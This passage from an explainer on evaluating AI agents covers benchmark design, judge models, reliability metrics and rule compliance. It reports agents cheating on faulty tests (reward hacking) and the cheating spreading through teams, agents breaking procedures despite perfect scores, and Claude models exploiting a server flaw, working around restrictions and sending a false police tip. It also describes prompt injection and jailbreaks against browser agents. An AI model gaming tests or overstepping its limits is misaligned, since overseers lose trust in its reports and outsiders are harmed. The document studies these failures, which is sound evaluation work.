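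A high correlation is also easier to get when the agents differ widely in ability, because almost any sensible test will separate a very weak agent from a very strong one. It is weak evidence that the generated tests can separate two good agents, or that each test has the right expected result. And since the comparison is with τ-bench, a generated benchmark could match it closely while sharing its faults.

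Human checking therefore remains important. ALMITA uses a language model to generate customer-support conversations but relies on people to filter them. Tasks taken from real projects need checking too. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro after the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human annotators flagged 249. The similar totals suggest that software can do much of this work, but they don't show how much the two lists overlap.

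### How well judge models agree with people

Grading is the other part of testing that developers want to automate. In 2024, Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues proposed agent-as-a-judge, in which the judge is an agent that can run code and look things up. The judge could query the airline's database for the fare class and then search the trajectory to see whether the tested agent had looked it up, whereas a language model without tools has only the text in its prompt. People still had to write the requirements for each task, and the judge answered yes or no on whether each requirement was met.

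*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the requirements as well. The researchers gave a coding assistant the source code and trajectories of 20 agents and had it decide what to measure and write the evaluation software. Each agent had one general and one specific version of the request, making 40 cases. When the assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and planned each evaluation before writing it, the software ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt in only 12 cases. One program graded travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

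The team then built EvalAgent, which gives the assistant reusable code, current software documentation and instructions on evaluation. It succeeded in 26 of the 40 cases. Nine of the 14 failures came from the same programming mistake, so fixing it could raise the success rate considerably.

Zhou and colleagues used a judge agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to compare EvalAgent's evaluations with the assistant's. Three human experts made the same comparisons without knowing which system produced each evaluation. The judge chose the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of 40 cases (97.5%). The judge agreed with the experts on only 75% of the 200 judgments underlying those verdicts, such as which evaluation had the more relevant measures.

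The 97.5% agreement is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because the experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons. If that percentage refers to the separate judgments, as it appears to, a judge that always chose EvalAgent would have agreed with the experts slightly more often overall than the real judge did. Agreement also varied greatly by question: it was 97.5% on the relevance of the measures but 50% on the quality of the plan. The experts agreed closely with one another, so unclear questions can't explain all of the judge's errors.

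The judge was also somewhat inconsistent. When Zhou and colleagues ran it three times on the same material, all three runs gave the same answer 76.3% of the time. These results suggest that a judge model is more dependable for choosing between two clearly different systems than for giving a single detailed verdict. They are only indirect evidence about grading agents, because the judge compared evaluation software and plans.

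HAL provides more direct evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 read 2,184 trajectories and flag particular behaviours, and people then checked a sample of the flags. These reviewers confirmed 87% of 49 flags for agents breaking instructions on AssistantBench, a web benchmark, and 94% of 36 on τ-bench's airline tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, they confirmed all 31 flags for agents checking their own results.

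These percentages measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many cases the judge missed. If a judge flagged ten airline runs for a skipped fare lookup and nine flags were right, its precision would be 90%, even if it had missed another 50 such runs. Checking for missed cases means reading runs that the judge did not flag, which the HAL team considered much harder with such long logs. The judge was still useful for finding unexpected problems. After the team had spent about $1,000 on runs with a harness from τ-bench's official code, the judge revealed that the harness gave agents examples taken from the test itself.

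Ordinary automated graders can disagree with people too. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 77.8% to 95.5% when the HAL team corrected the grading by hand. A given rate of grading errors may hardly matter when most agents fail, but the same rate can hide most of the remaining progress when the best agents nearly always succeed.

### The cost of judging

Yehudai and colleagues warn about judging costs, and HAL's logs give an idea of how large these can be. The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per run. At the September 2025 prices that HAL used, processing them all once would cost about $3,100 with GPT-5. With Claude Opus 4.1 it would cost about $37,500, nearly as much as the reported cost of the runs.

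A real bill could be lower, because logs often repeat earlier text with each new request and a judge could skip the repeats. It could be higher if the judge read each run several times to answer different questions or to check its consistency. Developers can save money by judging only a sample of runs, though a sample may miss rare failures. They can also use a judge model only for checks that simpler software can't handle. The airline could search every run for a fare lookup at almost no cost, and pay for a judge only to assess whether the agent had explained a refusal clearly.

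## Do agent tests measure safety, reliability and obedience to rules?

The last gap in the survey's 2025 version, "Safety and compliance", covers several qualities that need different tests. An agent that skips a required fare lookup on every run is consistent, but it breaks the rule every time. Another agent might follow the rule with ordinary customers but break it when someone types an instruction into the passenger-name field.

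### How τ-bench can include rules and miss violations

Yehudai and colleagues compare eight well-known benchmarks and mark only τ-bench as including safety constraints. Elsewhere they criticise its metrics for overlooking policy violations. Both statements are correct, because τ-bench gives the agent a policy to follow but grades only the outcome.

Some rules do affect the grade. If the policy forbids changing a basic economy ticket, the correct database has no change in it, and an agent that makes the change fails. But rules about how the agent should work often don't affect what ends up in the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *τ-bench*, called full marks a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for success, since an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. They accepted this weakness to get a fast, objective grader.

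Graders can miss many errors and rule violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks trajectories against the agent's instructions. It found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a judge model flagged 63 airline runs by Mistral-Large-3 that had full marks, and a manual check confirmed 60 of them. In one, the agent quoted a total of $282 when its tool results implied $542. In another, it offered a $100 certificate to a customer who didn't qualify.

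The 83% figure counts minor and serious violations equally, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. The manual check covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Still, a high τ-bench score is poor evidence that an agent follows procedure.

### Reliability over repeated runs

A company also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs at a task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs. It suits programming problems, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an airline can't do that with a customer's booking.

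Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%, while its pass@8 is practically 100%. Another agent always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 58%. The second agent is easier to use, because the airline could send the unreliable kinds of request to its staff.

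GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

Estimating pass^k takes some care. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, Yao and colleagues use this formula for each task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

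C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeds. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, it would average about 55% over many sets of ten attempts, while the formula would average the correct 43%. The formula needs at least k runs of every task, which makes reliability expensive to measure.

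pass^k also inherits the grader's faults. An agent that skips the fare lookup for a customer with a flexible ticket would pass all eight runs.

### Scoring obedience to rules

A benchmark can also count obedience to rules in its score. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three web applications, including GitLab, where programmers manage code. The rules fall into six groups. Some require the agent to get the user's consent before an irreversible step, while others limit it to certain pages or forbid it to invent data. When instructions conflict, the organisation's rules take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the task.

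The main score, Completion under Policy (CuP), is 1 if the agent completes the task and breaks no rule, and 0 otherwise. The airline agent would get 1 for completion, but its CuP would be 0 if a rule required a fare lookup before any change.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The last column of the table shows how often the agent completed the task and obeyed every rule in all three attempts.

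| Agent | Completed | CuP | Completions that broke no rule | Compliant success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% | 5% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% | 3% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% | 2% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% within the rules. Both figures are generous because they count a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. WebVoyager appears to follow the rules best, which Levy and colleagues think is because it gave up before reaching the situations where most rules apply.

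CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although completion hardly changed. Part of this drop occurs because more rules give an agent more chances to break one. An agent that followed each rule 90% of the time would follow all five only 59% of the time, even if the extra rules didn't confuse it.

The scores also depend on how software detects violations. To check that an agent asked for consent, the grader looks for wording in the agent's message that is similar to a required template. An agent that asked properly in its own words could therefore fail.

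Yehudai and colleagues recommend "guardrail" metrics, which are close to CuP and penalise an agent for completing a task through forbidden actions, such as deleting a company's live database. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes forbidden actions from omitted requirements, such as failing to identify the customer. A guardrail metric has to include both, because one that covered only forbidden actions wouldn't necessarily catch the airline agent, which made a permitted write but skipped a required step before it.

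### One combined score or several

Under a combined score such as CuP, an agent can't make up for broken rules by finishing more tasks, but the score also hides differences that matter to a company. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 bookings but breaks a rule in 30 of them. Another completes 60 within the rules and hands the other 40 to staff without changing anything. Both have a CuP of 60%, but most airlines would prefer the second.

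Compliance alone is no better as a measure, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test built on customer-management software, shows why compliance and task completion need to be reported separately. In 2,640 trials on tasks with at least one prohibition or protected record, the agents respected all of them 91.2% of the time. Most failures on those tasks came from unfinished work, but a reader who saw only the combined score could easily blame disobedience.

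Agents broke rules more often in *BABA-Bench* (2026), where they act on behalf of patients. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs (46.7%), but only 667 runs (33.8%) also followed procedure. The other 254 runs that reached every outcome included 164 in which the agent lacked a necessary permission and 88 in which it took a prohibited action; some had both faults. Across all runs, the most common permission failure was exchanging a patient's information without consent. The model that completed the most cases was not the one that followed procedure best, so a clinic that cares about privacy would have chosen the wrong model if it had ranked them by completion.

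The best report would give completion, compliance and the combined score (CuP), and count serious violations separately. CuP gives zero to both an agent that forgets a confirmation message and one that deletes customer records. Levy and colleagues partly address this with a risk ratio, which divides the number of violations in each group of rules by the number of rules in that group. The ratio shows which kinds of rule an agent breaks, but not how much harm resulted.

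It can also be hard to assign blame for a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases where an agent breaks a rule because it can't see a fact that the rule depends on. For instance, an airline agent might be unable to tell that a booking is under a fraud investigation. This is still a violation, but a better model wouldn't prevent it if the harness didn't provide the fact. Even deciding whether a violation occurred can require someone to read the run. Wu and Gong reviewed 600 runs by hand and changed 32 of the original labels (5.3%).

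Ambiguous rules, the subject of *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), can make a sensible agent look disobedient. For example, if an airline requires an agent to check the fare class before "any change", the rule may or may not cover a new seat on the same flight. A benchmark scored on one reading will fail an agent that followed the other.

### Harmful requests, hostile text and bias

In the examples so far, the user has asked for something legitimate. AgentHarm, by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request, and SafeArena does the same for agents that use websites. The airline agent could score perfectly on both even if it fails to check a fare, because refusing harmful requests is a different skill.

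*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly and studies rule-breaking within harmless work. It compares rules the agent must find in its working environment with the same rules stated in the user's request. A related benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with the agent's rules. These tests are closer to the pressures of office work, where an agent is more likely to break a rule to meet a target than to receive a criminal request.

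Another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent will read, such as a web page or a form field, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. One rule in ST-WebAgentBench requires the agent to ignore commands hidden in a "Job Title" field. Levy and colleagues point out that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe agent, citing work in which jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) still succeeded when the model controlled a browser. They had to write each attack in their own tests by hand, and they say their security checks focus on prompt injection and leave out much of what an attacker might try.

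An average success rate can make attacks look less dangerous than they are. An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure from the attacker's side is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an attack works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of at least one success. A company that tested each attack only once would probably conclude that its agent was safe.

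There is much less evidence on bias. Yehudai and colleagues ask for tests of "bias mitigation" but don't explain what those should measure. Among these benchmarks, τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench, comes closest to testing this. According to *CAST* (2026), τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personas and tests fairness along with robustness and personalisation. Of its 218 tasks, 60 are for an airline and 20 for remote healthcare.

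Varied personas aren't enough to establish unfair treatment, since customers who behave differently may need different handling. A stricter test would keep the request and the ticket identical, change only the customer's name, and compare the results. A tester would need roughly 700 runs for each group of customers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level.

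### When agents learn from one another

The survey cites Hammond and colleagues (2025) when it warns that agents may pose new risks when they interact, but it doesn't describe a test that would reveal those risks. Vaid (2026) provides one in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

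Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, because its instructions forbade doing so. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

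The cause was a sentence in the harness's prompt telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams without it. This small change to the prompt had more effect than having teammates.

Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

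Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show the agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. In the label experiments, agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. They also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Both explanations probably apply, so better labels would remove the permission but leave the method available unless the cheat was deleted.

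Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether one cheat could spread through a large group. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

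Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating does not always spread. The experiments used only programming tasks with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

They do show that a test of one agent can miss how the same model behaves in a group. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. The result also makes lenient graders look more dangerous. Suppose an airline stored its agents' successful runs as examples for other agents. If a grader passed the run without a fare lookup, the other agents could learn to skip the lookup too, although nobody has tested that case.

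### Realistic tests can do real harm

If a realistic test uses the live internet, an agent's mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

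In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found that the tip had gone to spam and that no investigator had received it.

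The test's instructions were partly at fault. They told Claude not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A grader that checked only whether the agent had completed the form would have passed the run.

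In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has turned it off for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

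Closed copies of websites avoid this harm, but they can't reproduce everything an agent would meet online. They can still test for what Anthropic calls "persistence", the fault it found in most of its cases, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark that puts written procedures in the files of ten fictional companies, includes tasks where stopping is the correct result.
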